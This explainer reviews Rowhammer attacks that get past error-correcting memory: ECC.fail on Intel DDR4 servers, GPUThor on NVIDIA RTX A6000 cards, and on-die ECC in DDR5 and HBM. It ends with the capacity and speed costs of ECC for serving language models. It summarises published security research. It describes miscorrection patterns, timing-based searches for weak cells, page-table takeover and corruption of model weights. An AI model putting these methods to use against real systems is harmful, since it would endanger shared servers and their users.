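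Even flips that ECC repairs can leak information. RAMBleed, a later attack on DDR3 servers, used them to read data. Whether a cell flips depends on the bits stored next to it, so an attacker can infer those bits by detecting flips from the delay that correction causes.

### ECC.fail on DDR4 servers

DDR4 memory added Target Row Refresh trackers inside its chips as another layer of protection. Cojocar and colleagues had expected combining these with ECC to make attacks much harder. For six years, nobody published a successful attack on a DDR4 server with ECC switched on. Then, in *ECC.fail*, Kamadan, Wang and colleagues (2025) got past both defences on an Intel server with default settings.

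The researchers began with 30 server memory modules made by Hynix between 2017 and 2022. All 30 had bit flips on a test rig that gave them full control over the memory commands, and 24 also had bit flips in a real server with ECC disabled. To learn the error-correcting code, the researchers recorded the traffic between processor and memory with a logic analyser. The equipment cost about $3,000 second-hand.

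Intel's Skylake and Cascade Lake processors use much longer codewords than their predecessors, with 512 data bits and 64 check bits. The overhead is still 12.5%, but the code is designed to correct more errors than SECDED. The controller can correct several at once if they all come from one chip, and it corrected up to five in the tests. Errors from two or more chips are supposed to stop the machine.

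Valid codewords in this scheme can still differ in as few as four bits. Kamadan and colleagues found 1,186 sets of four flips that turn one valid codeword into another, and the hardware detects none of them. Such sets hardly ever occurred in the memory they tested. But 275 of them have two bits on one chip (A) and one on each of two others (B and C), and for these, two flips are enough. If only the bits on B and C flip, the word differs from another valid codeword only on chip A. The controller can change any number of bits on a single chip, so it treats chip A as faulty and changes its two correct bits, leaving four wrong bits in the data it delivers.

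This is the same miscorrection as in the eight-bit example, but it needs one fewer flip. The ability to repair a whole chip protects against a common hardware failure, but it made the attacker's task easier. On 19 of the 24 vulnerable modules, the researchers found an average of about 3,100 to 8,500 places per gigabyte, depending on the type of module, where two weak cells lay in such positions. The other five had almost none.

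The code works well against accidental flips, which it was designed to handle. The bits of a codeword lie on 18 chips, which makes about 157,000 pairs of bits on different chips. The sets that Kamadan and colleagues listed account for at most 275 harmful pairs, or less than 0.2%. Larger sets may add some more, but two accidental flips in one codeword are rare, and if they fell on different chips they would most likely stop the machine, as intended. Multiplying small probabilities like these, the normal way to judge a memory code, doesn't work against an attacker, who can search a gigabyte for the few places where both cells of a harmful pair are weak, obtain the rows on either side and make both cells flip within the same few milliseconds.

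The attacker still has to find these places without crashing the server. The long delays that ECCploit exploited were gone, but accessing a faulty codeword still takes three to four times as long as usual because the controller rereads it three times before correcting it. Testing even a single data bit could crash the server, because hammering could also flip check bits in the same codeword and produce an uncorrectable error. The researchers therefore first identified codewords with weak check bits and left them out of the search.

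They then ran the whole procedure 20 times, starting from randomly selected rows.

| Server load | Runs | Average time to a flip that ECC failed to stop | Runs that ended in a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 10 | 2.5 hours | 0 |
| Running a standard benchmark | 10 | 10.4 hours | 5 |

The second line is closer to conditions in a data centre, where other customers' programs are running. Under those conditions, half of the attempts would have exposed the attack by crashing the server. Every attempt also caused corrected errors, which the server logged, so an operator who watches the logs might notice the search. As a demonstration, the team altered an RSA public key in the server's memory. In the successful cases, factoring the altered 1,024-bit keys took from under 100 seconds to 55 minutes, after which the server accepted forged signatures.

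This is stronger evidence against ECC than the 2019 attacks, because the server's error handling worked as intended and would have stopped the machine at an uncorrectable error. But it covers less hardware. The complete attack ran on one Intel processor with one type of Hynix module, and the method for evading Target Row Refresh was specific to Hynix. The researchers left Samsung and Micron modules, AMD processors and DDR5 to later work. They informed Intel in January 2025, and Intel considered the issue out of scope.

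Neither team tried to damage a neural network. An attacker could do so by causing a false repair in a codeword that holds weights, without reaching a page table or a key, as long as the repair changes bits that matter to the model. GPUs use different memory and codes from these servers, but Lin and colleagues found the same weakness in an A6000, whose ECC miscorrected some triple flips.

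## How far does ECC protect GPU memory?

In 2025, the standard advice to owners of NVIDIA's workstation cards was to switch on ECC. ECC would have repaired all eight flips that Lin and colleagues found with GPUHammer, since no two were in the same row. On the attack's website, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) wrote that ECC could mitigate the risk. NVIDIA made a stronger claim in a security notice that July, saying the researchers had shown that "enabling System-Level ECC mitigates the Rowhammer problem" (quoted in The Hacker News, *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000*, 2026). System-level ECC is the kind that the memory controller computes, outside the memory chips.

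That was true of the flips known at the time. But Lin and colleagues had not tried to get past ECC with either GPUHammer or their next attack, GPUBreach.

In August 2026 the group published GPUThor, an attack that took over a computer through an A6000 with ECC on. NVIDIA issued a new notice that month. OSG (2026), a consortium that pools computing power for researchers, summarised the notice for its members, saying they should still enable ECC but combine it with the IOMMU and not treat ECC alone as a complete mitigation.

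### Tens of thousands of flips per bank

The earlier GPU attacks opened all the rows they used about equally often. Most of those rows were decoys for the trackers inside the memory chips, so the aggressor row received only a small share of the activations. GPUThor, developed by Lin and colleagues, gives an aggressor row a much larger share, up to 110,000 activations per refresh window. That is about nine times the number needed to flip the weakest cell on their A6000.

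They hammered four banks on each of four cards for 24 hours per bank, with ECC off. Flips per gigabyte ranged from 72,768 on the A4000 to 377,552 on the A5000, compared with 16 for GPUHammer. The strongest attacks on DDR4 have reached about 550,000. The extra flips also sped up the page-table attack. On the A6000 with ECC off, the time from the start of the search to control of the GPU's memory fell from almost 22 hours to 1.1 minutes.

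The often-quoted 23,500-fold improvement compares GPUThor on the A5000 with GPUHammer on the A6000. In tests of both attacks on the same card, GPUThor produced 143 times as many flips as GPUHammer on the A5000 and 2,602 times as many on the A6000.

A card's Rowhammer threshold is a poor predictor of how many flips it will produce, because it describes only the weakest cell. The A5000 had the highest threshold of the four cards, 15,800 activations, and by far the most flips. The number of weak cells matters more for ECC, because it determines how often two flips occur in the same codeword.

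Lin and colleagues believe that each codeword on these cards holds 16 bytes of data, so they counted the 16-byte blocks with more than one flip. Across the 16 banks, they found 387 blocks with two flips and two blocks with three flips. The A5000 accounted for 306 of the double flips and both of the triple flips. These counts also come from searches with ECC off, so they show the errors ECC would have had to handle.

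### Why density decides

The paper does not calculate how many double flips to expect, but its figures allow a rough estimate. If *n* flips fall at random among *N* blocks, they form about *n*²/2 pairs, and the two flips in a pair share a block with probability 1/*N*. The expected number of double flips is therefore about *n*²/(2*N*), as in the birthday problem. A bank of the A5000 holds 64 mebibytes, or about 4.2 million blocks of 16 bytes, and it had 23,597 flips on average. That gives an estimate of 66 double flips per bank, compared with the 40 to 137 that the researchers found.

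The table applies the same estimate to the other cards. Each A6000 bank has 8.4 million blocks, twice as many as a bank on any of the other three cards.

| Card and attack | Flips per gigabyte | Flips per bank | Double flips per bank, estimated | Double flips per bank, found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A6000, GPUHammer | 16 | 2 | 0.0000001 | none |
| A4000, GPUThor | 72,768 | 4,548 | 2.5 | 1 to 6 |
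| A4500, GPUThor | 75,024 | 4,689 | 2.6 | 0 to 6 |
| A6000, GPUThor | 114,488 | 14,311 | 12 | 5 to 26 |
| A5000, GPUThor | 377,552 | 23,597 | 66 | 40 to 137 |

Two flips form a single pair, so GPUHammer had one chance in 8.4 million of producing a double flip in a given bank. For GPUThor, the estimates are slightly below the measured averages, at 66 against 77 for the A5000 and 12 against 13 for the A6000. Differences between banks explain at least part of the gap, because a bank with more flips than average raises the number of double flips by more than a bank with fewer lowers it. The estimate for the A5000's worst bank, which had 31,797 flips, is 121 double flips.

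Counting in larger blocks of 32 bytes provides a check. There are half as many blocks, so the estimate doubles. The researchers found 782 double flips in these blocks, almost exactly twice 387, so the weak cells seem to be scattered roughly at random.

The expected number of double flips grows with the square of the number of flips, so ECC can look safe until shortly before it fails. Hu and colleagues' GDDRHammer produced 94.8 flips per bank on an A6000, nearly fifty times as many as GPUHammer. Even so, the estimate is only 0.0005 double flips per bank, or about a one-in-five chance of finding one on the whole card. GPUThor produced about 150 times as many flips as GDDRHammer, which multiplies the expected number of double flips by about 23,000.

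The number of triple flips grows with the cube of *n*. It is about *n*³/6*N*² by estimate, or one triple flip in every eight banks of an A5000. The researchers found two in four banks, but two cases are too few to show that the estimate is wrong.

On all four cards, more than 99% of the flips were the only flip in their block, so ECC would have repaired them. An attacker can ignore those and look for blocks with more than one flip.

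### Results with ECC switched on

The researchers could test ECC only on their own A6000, because they rented the A4000, A4500 and A5000 from a cloud provider that did not let them enable it. In four banks of the A6000's memory, they caused 94 detected uncorrectable errors (DUEs) and one case of silent data corruption.

That is about one DUE per hour of hammering, and clearly more than the 53 double flips found on the A6000 with ECC off. Two differences may explain the increase. With ECC on, the check bits can flip as well as the data, and the researchers spent about a day per bank on each pattern of test data instead of a day on all of them together. They estimate that an A5000 with ECC on would have a DUE every 20 minutes, but they projected this from the flips they saw with ECC off.

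Some press reports mix up the two sets of results. According to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*, the attack gives an ordinary program full control of the host computer on all four cards with ECC enabled. The paper shows this only for the A6000. The article also presents the 387 double flips and two triple flips as results with ECC on. TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* lists the four cards directly below the statement that GPUThor defeats ECC, which could mislead readers in the same way.

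The Hacker News correctly reports the takeover only for the A6000. It also reports 11 detected uncorrectable errors (DUEs) and one silent corruption in a day of hammering one memory bank, or about one DUE every two hours. Those figures appear to come from an earlier version of the paper.

An A5000 with ECC on would probably do worse than the A6000 if it uses the same error-correcting code, since it has more double and triple flips. There is much less reason to think the result extends to data-centre cards. The Next Web suggests that the takeover might work on the A100. Lin and colleagues argue that the A100's ECC would also miscorrect triple flips, but this matters only if someone can produce triple flips there. GPUHammer found no flips on an A100, and GPUThor found none on an A30, another Ampere card with HBM.

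GPUThor also failed to produce flips on an RTX 4090, an L4, an L40, several Ada workstation cards, a laptop RTX 3080 and an A10, in tests that hammered one gigabyte of memory on each. The A10 result is the most surprising because that card has the same processor design as the A6000 and also uses GDDR6. Lin and colleagues suggest that such cards either have different trackers, which would need a more sophisticated attack, or are not vulnerable. Because no bits flipped, these tests don't show how well ECC works on those cards.

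### What the card does after an uncorrectable error

When an Ampere workstation card detects an uncorrectable error, it aborts every program running on it and stays unusable until a reset. An attacker who wants to interrupt a service therefore needs only a double flip. Lin and colleagues calculated how much downtime this could cause for a cloud operator, using a repair time of 0.3 hours from a study of data-centre GPUs. With one uncorrectable error per hour of operation, the machine would be out of service 22.7% of the time, or about five and a half hours a day.

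Server cards from the A100 onwards can confine such an error to the program that triggered it, so other customers' programs keep running. The four cards in the study lack this feature.

The card also retires the damaged row and permanently replaces it with a spare at the next reset. Lin and colleagues, citing NVIDIA's documentation, say each bank has eight spare rows. After a ninth DUE in one bank, or 512 on the whole card, the card reports a failure that entitles the owner to a replacement. Their A6000 reached this point within 18 hours. They point out that a dishonest owner could use Rowhammer to get a new card.

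Retiring rows works well when a few cells wear out, because the faulty cells are gone after the repair. An attacker can simply move on to the next weak pair until the spares run out. After that, the card keeps using any further row that fails, and hammering it causes the same error again, even after a restart. For the attacker, this is an improvement, since an attack on a page table requires flips that recur in the same place. (During their measurements, the researchers prevented the card from retiring rows, which an ordinary user could not do.)

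### The 10 milliseconds before the card stops

Detecting a double flip protects data only if the machine stops before a program uses the damaged word. One of the Xeon servers in the ECCploit study did not stop. The A6000 stops programs only about 10 milliseconds after a DUE, and they can read the corrupted data before then.

Lin and colleagues used this delay to attack page tables. Of the 94 DUEs, 26 changed bits in a usable part of a page-table entry, as did the silent corruption. A program can't obtain new memory after a DUE, so the researchers had to predict where the altered entry would lead and have a second page table waiting there. They could predict this because they assumed only one user was running programs on the card, which makes its memory layout repeatable. They did not demonstrate a takeover with ECC on while several customers shared the card.

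What the attacker gains depends on the type of error:

| | Double flip | Triple flip |
|---|---|---|
| Card's response | detects an error it can't repair | records a successful repair |
| Cases on the A6000 with ECC on | 94 | 1 |
| Cases usable against page tables | 26 | 1 |
| Time available to the attacker | about 10 milliseconds | no limit |
| Administrator rights on the host | only with the IOMMU off | also with the IOMMU on |

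After a double flip, the attacking program has 10 milliseconds to act before the GPU crashes. If the IOMMU is off, it can write directly to the computer's main memory and give itself administrator rights in less than a millisecond. It keeps those rights after the crash. This assumes the attacker has already learned where the operating system stores the rights, which other published attacks can reveal. If the IOMMU is on, the attacker needs the longer GPUBreach method, which is hard to complete in time.

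After the triple flip, nothing crashed, and the GPUBreach method worked as it had without ECC. This is the more serious result because the attack got past both protections that NVIDIA now recommends, but the evidence is one triple flip on one card. The estimate for random flips is only about 0.03 triple flips in four banks of an A6000, so the researchers may have been lucky, or their attack may flip more cells than the counts with ECC off suggest. Repeating the test on another A6000 might require searching many more banks.

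Before the takeover, the attacker has to find suitable cells without crashing the card. Reading a repaired word takes longer on the DDR3 and DDR4 servers, but not on the A6000. However, the A6000 counts its repairs, and any user can read the count. A program also finishes later if a repair occurs while it runs. In one test, it took 7.6 milliseconds instead of 4.5. This was enough for the researchers to locate the weak cells one at a time, without flipping two together.

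The search took about four days, and the takeover itself took less than two minutes. With ECC off, the attack on the same card had taken 1.1 minutes, so ECC made it take about 5,000 times as long. That delay would stop an attacker with brief access to a card, but not a malicious program that can run on a workstation for a week.

### Which code does the A6000 use?

NVIDIA has not published its error-correcting code, but Lin and colleagues inferred from the errors that it uses 8 check bits for every 16 bytes of data. In each detected but uncorrectable error (DUE), at least two bits had flipped within the same 32 bytes. In some other cases, the card repaired two flips within 32 bytes at the same time. The researchers concluded that each 32-byte unit contains two SECDED codewords with interleaved data, each able to correct one flipped bit and detect two.

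The capacity an RTX A6000 loses to ECC is consistent with the total number of check bits. In *Different VRAM Capacity on Two RTX A6000 GPUs (PNY vs. NVIDIA)*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user asks why one A6000 shows 49,140 mebibytes of memory and another only 46,068. The ECC setting caused the difference of 3,072 mebibytes, which is exactly one sixteenth of the card's 48 gibibytes.

However, a codeword of this kind is 136 bits long, too long to be SECDED. Such a code can still correct any single-bit flip, but it necessarily decodes some double-bit flips as single-bit ones.

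A counting argument, which is not in the paper, gives a minimum for the number of harmful pairs, meaning double flips that look like a single flip. To repair every single flip, the code needs a different syndrome, or pattern of failed checks, for each of the 136 positions. Eight checks allow 256 patterns. When two positions flip together, the checks that fail are those that fail for exactly one of them. Combining one chosen position's syndrome in this way with each of the 136 syndromes gives another set of 136 patterns. Since only 256 patterns exist, the two sets share at least 16. These 16 patterns belong to 8 pairs of positions, and if both bits of such a pair flip, the syndrome is the same as for a single flip in the chosen position. The same holds for each of the 136 positions, so at least 1,088 of the 9,180 possible pairs, or about 12%, are harmful.

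If the inferred code were right and the weak cells were randomly placed, the card should have silently miscorrected at least a dozen double flips in addition to the 94 it detected. The researchers report one silent corruption, which was a triple flip. Unless their search missed the others, the real code detects double flips better than the one they describe.

The damaged data also seem inconsistent with ordinary SECDED, whose decoder changes at most one bit per codeword. After a DUE, the researchers found between 2 and 13 wrong bits, about five on average, so the card itself had changed several correct bits. These extra changes always appeared in the same positions relative to the original flips, which suggests that the decoding caused them.

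Two SECDED codewords would need nine check bits each, or 18 for every 32 bytes of data, but the card reserves only enough memory for 17. The card may instead use a single code with 16 check bits for all 32 bytes that repairs all single flips and some double flips. This would fit in the available space and explain the double repairs, but nobody outside NVIDIA has confirmed it.

Researchers worked out which combinations of bit flips the error-correcting codes in servers would miss. For the A6000, outsiders can so far only collect errors and observe how the card handles them, so it is hard to judge how well ECC protects its memory.

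### From page tables to weights

Lin and colleagues did not try to damage a model's weights with ECC on. But ECC corrects single flips, so it would have repaired the exponent flips that GPUHammer used to ruin image classifiers.

A double flip in the weights would mainly cause an outage. The model could compute with wrong weights for up to 10 milliseconds, but the processor can't send new commands to the GPU after a detected uncorrectable error (DUE). Copying a result out of the GPU normally requires such a command, so a wrong answer would rarely reach a user. After the reset, the operator has to reload the weights.

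A triple flip would be worse, because the model would keep running. On the A6000, ECC miscorrected a triple flip by flipping a fourth bit. Sixteen bytes hold eight 16-bit weights, so if the four wrong bits fell at random, there would be a 23% chance that at least one was the top exponent bit of a weight. The attacker would also have to place the victim's weights in those 16 bytes. The GPUHammer team achieved this kind of placement with ECC off and one particular memory manager. An attacker who skipped the slow search and hammered at random would crash the card dozens of times for every silent error, judging by the 94 DUEs.

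An attacker can reach the weights more easily through the page tables. When an attacker who controls them overwrites a weight, the memory controller computes new check bits to match, so ECC detects no error. After a triple flip, the attacker could overwrite weights while the model is answering requests. After a double flip, the card stops too soon for the changes to matter, but the attacker may still have administrator rights on the host and could alter the stored copy of the model. The GPUThor paper demonstrates the necessary access on an A6000 with ECC on, but does not use it against a model.

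## Does error correction inside the memory chip protect HBM, GDDR7 and DDR5?

Newer kinds of memory have an error-correcting code inside each chip, called on-die ECC, which the A6000's GDDR6 lacks. This is in addition to any system-level ECC. The chip computes its own check bits when data arrive, stores them in extra cells, and uses them to correct errors before sending the data out.

Manufacturers added this code to cope with unreliable cells, not to stop attackers. As cells shrink, they hold less charge and differ more from one another, so nearly every chip contains a few cells that lose data too soon. *Cerberus* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) explains that on-die ECC lets manufacturers sell such chips as fault-free, which raises the share of usable chips. Manufacturers also prefer to hide internal errors, partly because of warranty claims, so the controller normally receives neither the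 check bits nor any report of the corrections.

DDR5 chips store 8 check bits for every 128 data bits, which is enough to correct one flip but too few to detect every double flip. The code Lin and colleagues inferred for the A6000 has the same limit.

Outsiders can work out these hidden codes. In *Bit-Exact ECC Recovery (BEER)* (2020), researchers left memory chips at 80°C without a refresh for 2 to 22 minutes, so that many cells lost their charge. Only a charged cell can fail this way, so an error in an uncharged cell must be a miscorrection by the chip. The positions of these miscorrections reveal the code. Chips from all three manufacturers in the study had the same layout, with two interleaved codewords of 128 data bits each in every 32 bytes.

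### How two flips become three

A small example shows how the two codes can interfere. Suppose the controller writes 10110100, the eight-bit SECDED codeword for the data 1010, to a chip that adds its own Hamming code. The chip stores twelve bits, with its check bits in positions 1, 2, 4 and 8 and the controller's eight bits in positions 3, 5, 6, 7, 9, 10, 11 and 12.

Hammering then flips the controller's third and sixth bits, which the chip stores in positions 6 and 10. Since 6 is 2 + 4 and 10 is 2 + 8, check 2 covers both flipped bits and still passes, while checks 4 and 8 cover one each and fail. The chip adds 4 and 8 to get 12, so it flips the bit in position 12, which is the controller's last bit and was correct.

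| Step | Controller's eight bits | Wrong bits |
|---|---|---|
| Controller writes the codeword | 10110100 | 0 |
| Hammering flips bits 3 and 6 | 10010000 | 2 |
| Chip changes bit 8 | 10010001 | 3 |
| Controller changes bit 5 | 10011001 | 4 |

Without the on-die code, the controller would have received two flips and reported an uncorrectable error. With the code, it receives three, which look like a single flip in position 5. The controller changes that bit, all its checks pass, and the program gets 0100 instead of 1010.

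Kim and colleagues cite an estimate that, for real codes, on-die ECC turns about 45% of double flips into triple flips, and a SECDED code in the controller then miscorrects about 55% of those. About a quarter of double flips therefore become silent corruption. Without on-die ECC, the controller's code would have detected every double flip.

DDR5 limits this effect with a rule that Kim and colleagues call bounded fault. The chip's designer arranges the checks so that if several bits flip within one small region, typically 16 bits, any miscorrection stays in that region. A controller that repairs whole regions can then recover the data. The rule suits faults where a broken circuit damages neighbouring cells, but it gives no guarantee when the flips are in different regions. If two flips fall at random among 128 bits, they share a 16-bit region only 12% of the time.

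On-die ECC makes it harder for attackers to find weak cells. Attackers of DDR3 and DDR4 servers found them one at a time, from the delay that a correction caused, and then flipped several together. In a chip with on-die ECC, a single weak cell may leave no visible trace, because whether a bit comes out wrong depends on which other bits in its codeword have failed (*HARP*, 2021).

A desktop computer with DDR5 and no ECC in the memory controller doesn't halt after a double flip. The chip sends out two or three wrong bits as if they were good data, so an attacker can keep searching without the crashes that interrupted attacks on servers.

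### Which memories have on-die ECC?

The table combines what Lin and colleagues report in GPUHammer and GPUThor with the *Cerberus* paper and press accounts of NVIDIA's advice.

| Memory | Example | On-die ECC | System-level ECC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDDR6 | RTX A6000 | No | Optional, off by default |
| GDDR7 | RTX 5090 | Yes | On Blackwell workstation cards |
| HBM2e | A100 | Sources disagree | Yes |
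| HBM3 and HBM3E | H100, B100 | Yes | Yes |
| HBM4 | | Yes, repairs a group of 16 bits | Yes, 16 check bits per 32 bytes |
| DDR5 | Main memory | Yes, repairs one flip per 128 data bits | Only with ECC modules |

The experiments support the entry for GDDR6, because with system-level ECC off, attackers saw thousands of isolated flips that on-die ECC would have repaired. The GPUHammer paper says the A100's HBM2e has on-die ECC, but the later GPUThor paper by the same group mentions on-die ECC only for HBM3, HBM3E and GDDR7.

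On-die ECC and system-level ECC are easy to confuse. According to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*, NVIDIA explained in its 2025 advisory that on-die ECC turns on automatically in the Hopper and Blackwell cards that support it. NVIDIA still told owners of those generations to make sure system-level ECC was on. ITdaily's *Nvidia GPUs Vulnerable to Bitflip Attack; Enabling ECC Helps* includes the H100, H200 and B200 in its list of these cards.

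HBM4 has much stronger protection inside the chip than DDR5. It stores 32 on-die check bits for each 272-bit block, which contains 32 bytes of data and the controller's 16 check bits. The code can repair any number of flips within one 16-bit group. Like DDR5's rule, the code is designed for broken circuits, and two flips at random positions fall in the same group only about 5% of the time.

The chip can't repair the other 95%, but it should detect nearly all of them. Its 304 stored bits form 19 groups, each of which can be wrong in 65,535 ways, so about 1.2 million of the 4.3 billion possible results of the 32 checks match a repairable error. A random error in several groups would therefore look repairable about 0.03% of the time, which agrees with the 99.97% detection rate Kim and colleagues give.

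An HBM4 chip reports such errors through a severity pin, which signals little more than whether the chip corrected the error. The controller then runs its own check. Most systems use the controller's 16 check bits only to detect errors, because a detection-only code misses about 0.002% of bad blocks, while SECDED, which also corrects single-bit errors, misses about 0.4%.

Based on these figures, a double flip in HBM4 would usually cause an outage rather than silent corruption. But the figures are for random errors, not deliberate attacks. The error-correcting code on DDR4 servers also had very few harmful pairs of bits, but attackers found them by searching.

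System-level ECC is still necessary because the on-die code covers only the chip's interior. Kim and colleagues cite a field study of HBM3 in which systems still reported a substantial number of errors while on-die ECC was working. They suspect the errors come from the wiring between the stacked chips and the processor, among other parts.

### DDR5 flipped anyway

Lin and colleagues note in GPUThor that two Rowhammer attacks, ZenHammer and the more recent Phoenix, flipped bits in DDR5 modules despite on-die ECC. On-die ECC therefore does not reliably stop Rowhammer on DDR5.

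Whether on-die ECC hides bit flips again depends on how many occur in the same codeword. DDR5's on-die codewords hold 16 bytes of data, the same size as the blocks in which Lin and colleagues counted double flips on GDDR6 cards. On-die ECC like DDR5's would therefore have hidden all of GPUHammer's flips, but not GPUThor's double and triple flips.

*Enabling Effective Error Mitigation in Memory Chips That Use On-Die Error-Correcting Codes* (2022) considers on-die ECC unsuitable once more than about one bit in a million is wrong, or roughly 8,600 flips per gigabyte. GPUThor caused at least eight times that many flips per gigabyte on every GDDR6 card where it caused any.

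### No flips yet on HBM accelerators

The direct evidence on HBM in working GPUs consists of failed attacks. GPUHammer produced no bit flips on an A100, and GPUThor produced none on an A30, which has HBM2. NVIDIA also reported no flips when GPUThor's method was used on HBM2e cards, according to The Next Web.

There is less evidence about newer memory than press reports suggest. Lin and colleagues say on the GPUHammer website that the H100 and the RTX 5090 are not currently affected, but neither the GPUHammer paper nor the GPUThor paper reports hammering either card. ITdaily writes that cards with HBM or GDDR7 appear immune because of better error correction, which is a guess about the cause. Tom's Hardware and The Next Web mention unsuccessful attempts on GDDR7, but there is no GDDR7 card in GPUThor's list of tested cards or among the 25 cards that Hu and colleagues surveyed.

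HBM cells themselves are vulnerable to bit flips. *Read Disturbance in High Bandwidth Memory* reports flips in all six HBM2 chips that researchers hammered on test equipment. In the worst row, 247 of 8,192 bits flipped, or almost four for every 128 bits. If those flips were spread at random, about nine in ten codewords the size of DDR5's would contain at least two, which is more than a code that corrects one flip can fix. Programs on a GPU have far less control over the memory than this equipment does, so the result doesn't show how many flips an attacker could cause.

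Several explanations could account for the failed attacks, and they fit the two cards differently.

A higher threshold could explain the A100 result by itself. On the A6000, GPUHammer opened each aggressor row about 16,000 times per refresh window, just enough to flip the weak cells it found. Lin and colleagues cite a threshold of around 20,000 for HBM2. If the A100's memory is similar and the attack ran at the same rate, it would have fallen short even with no other defence. The explanation is weaker for the A30, because GPUThor reached 110,000 activations on the A6000.

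On-die ECC could also have hidden flips on the A100, if its memory has such a code. The four banks that Lin and colleagues hammered contain about 8.4 million 16-byte blocks. By the birthday estimate, if some 7,000 flips were scattered across those banks, there would still be a one-in-twenty chance that no block would contain two. The A6000 had eight flips in four banks, so the A100 could have had hundreds of times as many without the researchers noticing.

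By the same calculation, ECC could hide about 20,000 flips in the gigabyte of memory tested on the A30, again only if the chips correct one flip per 16 bytes. GPUThor's lowest count on a GDDR6 card was 72,768 flips per gigabyte, which would have produced about 39 double flips. ECC could therefore hide a moderate weakness on the A30, but not one as bad as on the GDDR6 cards.

Both cards could plausibly have better trackers. The HBM2 study found a chip containing a Rowhammer defence that is not mentioned in the HBM2 standard, and an attack that gets past the tracker in Samsung's GDDR6 may not work against a different one.

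The attacks may also have hammered the wrong rows. On the A6000, rows that disturb each other can be up to 15 apart in the apparent order, and HBM may use a different arrangement. The HBM2 study found large differences between the channels of a single chip, so results from four banks may not represent a whole card.

### How to tell the explanations apart

To separate these explanations, researchers would need to test chips of the same type on equipment that controls every command. They would start with refresh off and on-die ECC bypassed, then restore one protection at a time. Refresh has to be off at first because the trackers usually act during refresh commands. Turning it off for some milliseconds is safe, since BEER's chips went minutes without refresh before uncorrectable errors became frequent.

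| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Higher threshold | With refresh off and ECC bypassed, flips begin only at activation counts the GPU attack can't reach |
| Masking by ECC | Single flips appear when ECC is bypassed and vanish when it is restored |
| Better trackers | Flips appear with refresh off and vanish when it is on |
| Unsuitable attack | Flips appear with refresh and ECC on when the equipment chooses the rows, but not when it replays the GPU's commands |

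More than one result could apply to the same chip. If the chip has no way to bypass its ECC, researchers could use BEER's method to work out the code, then look for codewords with two or three errors.

GPU memory is hard to test because researchers lack the equipment. In 2025, Lin and colleagues knew of no openly available test platform for GDDR6, HBM2e or HBM3. Manufacturers also solder GPU memory in place, so researchers can't swap modules as they do with main memory.

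NVIDIA recommends data-centre products where security matters most, according to OSG's summary of the company's August 2026 notice. That is reasonable advice, since nobody in these studies flipped a bit in HBM from an ordinary GPU program. But the HBM tests covered only HBM2 and HBM2e, and an H100 or a B200 has newer memory with a different error-correcting code inside the chip.

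## What does ECC cost in GPU capacity, bandwidth and speed?

Turning on ECC uses 3 of an A6000's 48 gigabytes of memory and slows most programs by a few per cent. Data-centre cards with HBM store their check bits in a different place, so system-level ECC has almost no effect on the capacity, bandwidth or speed available to the user.

### Where the check bits are stored

GDDR cards lack the extra chips that store check bits on server memory modules and the extra wires that carry those bits to the controller. A GPU fetches each piece of data from a single memory chip, as *Characterizing and Mitigating Soft Errors in GPU DRAM* points out, so there is no obvious place to add a chip for check bits. A contributor to the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Pascal (PNY P5000)* suspects that the market for GDDR may also be too small for manufacturers to make a version with room for ECC.

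The controller therefore reserves part of the card's ordinary memory. A GPU reads at least 32 bytes at a time, according to *Implicit Memory Tagging* (Sullivan, Ibn Ziad and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2023). A SECDED code for 32 bytes needs ten check bits, which round up to two bytes, and the paper estimates that GDDR6 cards store that much for every 32 bytes of data. That overhead of 6.25% is half that of server memory. The estimate comes from a T4, a GDDR6 card that showed 6.25% less memory with ECC on, and it matches the 3 GB that a 48 GB A6000 loses.

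HBM has extra cells built in for the check bits, which buyers pay for in the price of the memory. Sullivan and colleagues report that HBM3 provides two extra bytes for every 32 bytes of data, outside the capacity that programs can use. NVIDIA's *CUDA C++ Best Practices Guide* says that HBM2 has "dedicated ECC resources" and describes its ECC as free of overhead except for scattered writes, which become somewhat slower, though much less so than on GDDR5 cards with ECC.

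### What 3 GB means for a language model

A language model with 22 billion FP16 weights, at two bytes each, takes up 44 GB. On a 48 GB card, that leaves 4 GB free without ECC but only 1 GB with it. The free memory has to hold the attention cache, which stores the state of running conversations and grows with every token (a word or piece of a word) that the model reads or writes.

The shortage is slightly less severe than those round figures suggest. Memory manufacturers count in gibibytes, which are 7% larger than a billion bytes, so an A6000 has about 7 gibibytes left for conversations without ECC and 4 with it. ECC still takes 3 gibibytes, or more than two-fifths of the space available without it.

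How many tokens fit depends on the model. Suppose it has 48 layers and keeps 2,048 numbers per layer for each token. vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, stores the cache in the same format as the model by default (*From Token Changes to Task Failures*, 2026). Each number therefore takes two bytes, and each token takes 192 kibibytes. The card then has room for about 38,000 tokens without ECC and 22,000 with it. The software also needs some of this memory, so fewer tokens fit in practice.

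ECC also reduces the largest FP16 model that fits on the card from 25.8 billion weights to 24.2 billion, with no memory set aside for a cache. An operator whose model falls between these sizes has to quantize it, use a second card or leave ECC off.

### Why reading takes longer

On a GDDR card, the check bits travel over the same wires as the data. Engineers usually call this in-band ECC. (Confusingly, Lin and colleagues call it out-of-band in GPUHammer, because the check bits occupy a separate region of memory.)

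The smallest possible transfer, a 32-byte block, gives a rough estimate of the bandwidth cost. One block of check bits covers 16 blocks of data. If a program reads all 16 in order and the controller fetches the check bits once, the read takes 17 transfers instead of 16, and the program loses 5.9% of its bandwidth. If the program reads single blocks from many distant places, each read needs a second transfer for the check bits, and the loss approaches 50%. NVIDIA has not published how its controllers schedule these transfers, so real losses could lie anywhere in between.

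NVIDIA puts the loss on GDDR cards at about 20% and warns that it can be higher for some access patterns. But this figure is old. The forum thread quotes a nearly identical passage from NVIDIA's tuning guide for Pascal cards, where the 20% refers to the GK210, a chip from the earlier Kepler generation. The current guide doesn't name the chip, so the figure seems to apply to every GDDR card.

### Measured slowdowns

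GPUHammer has the most careful measurements on a recent card. Lin and colleagues ran NVIDIA's sample programs and MLPerf Inference, an industry benchmark that times trained models, on an A6000 with ECC on and off. ECC reduced bandwidth by up to 12% and slowed the machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%.

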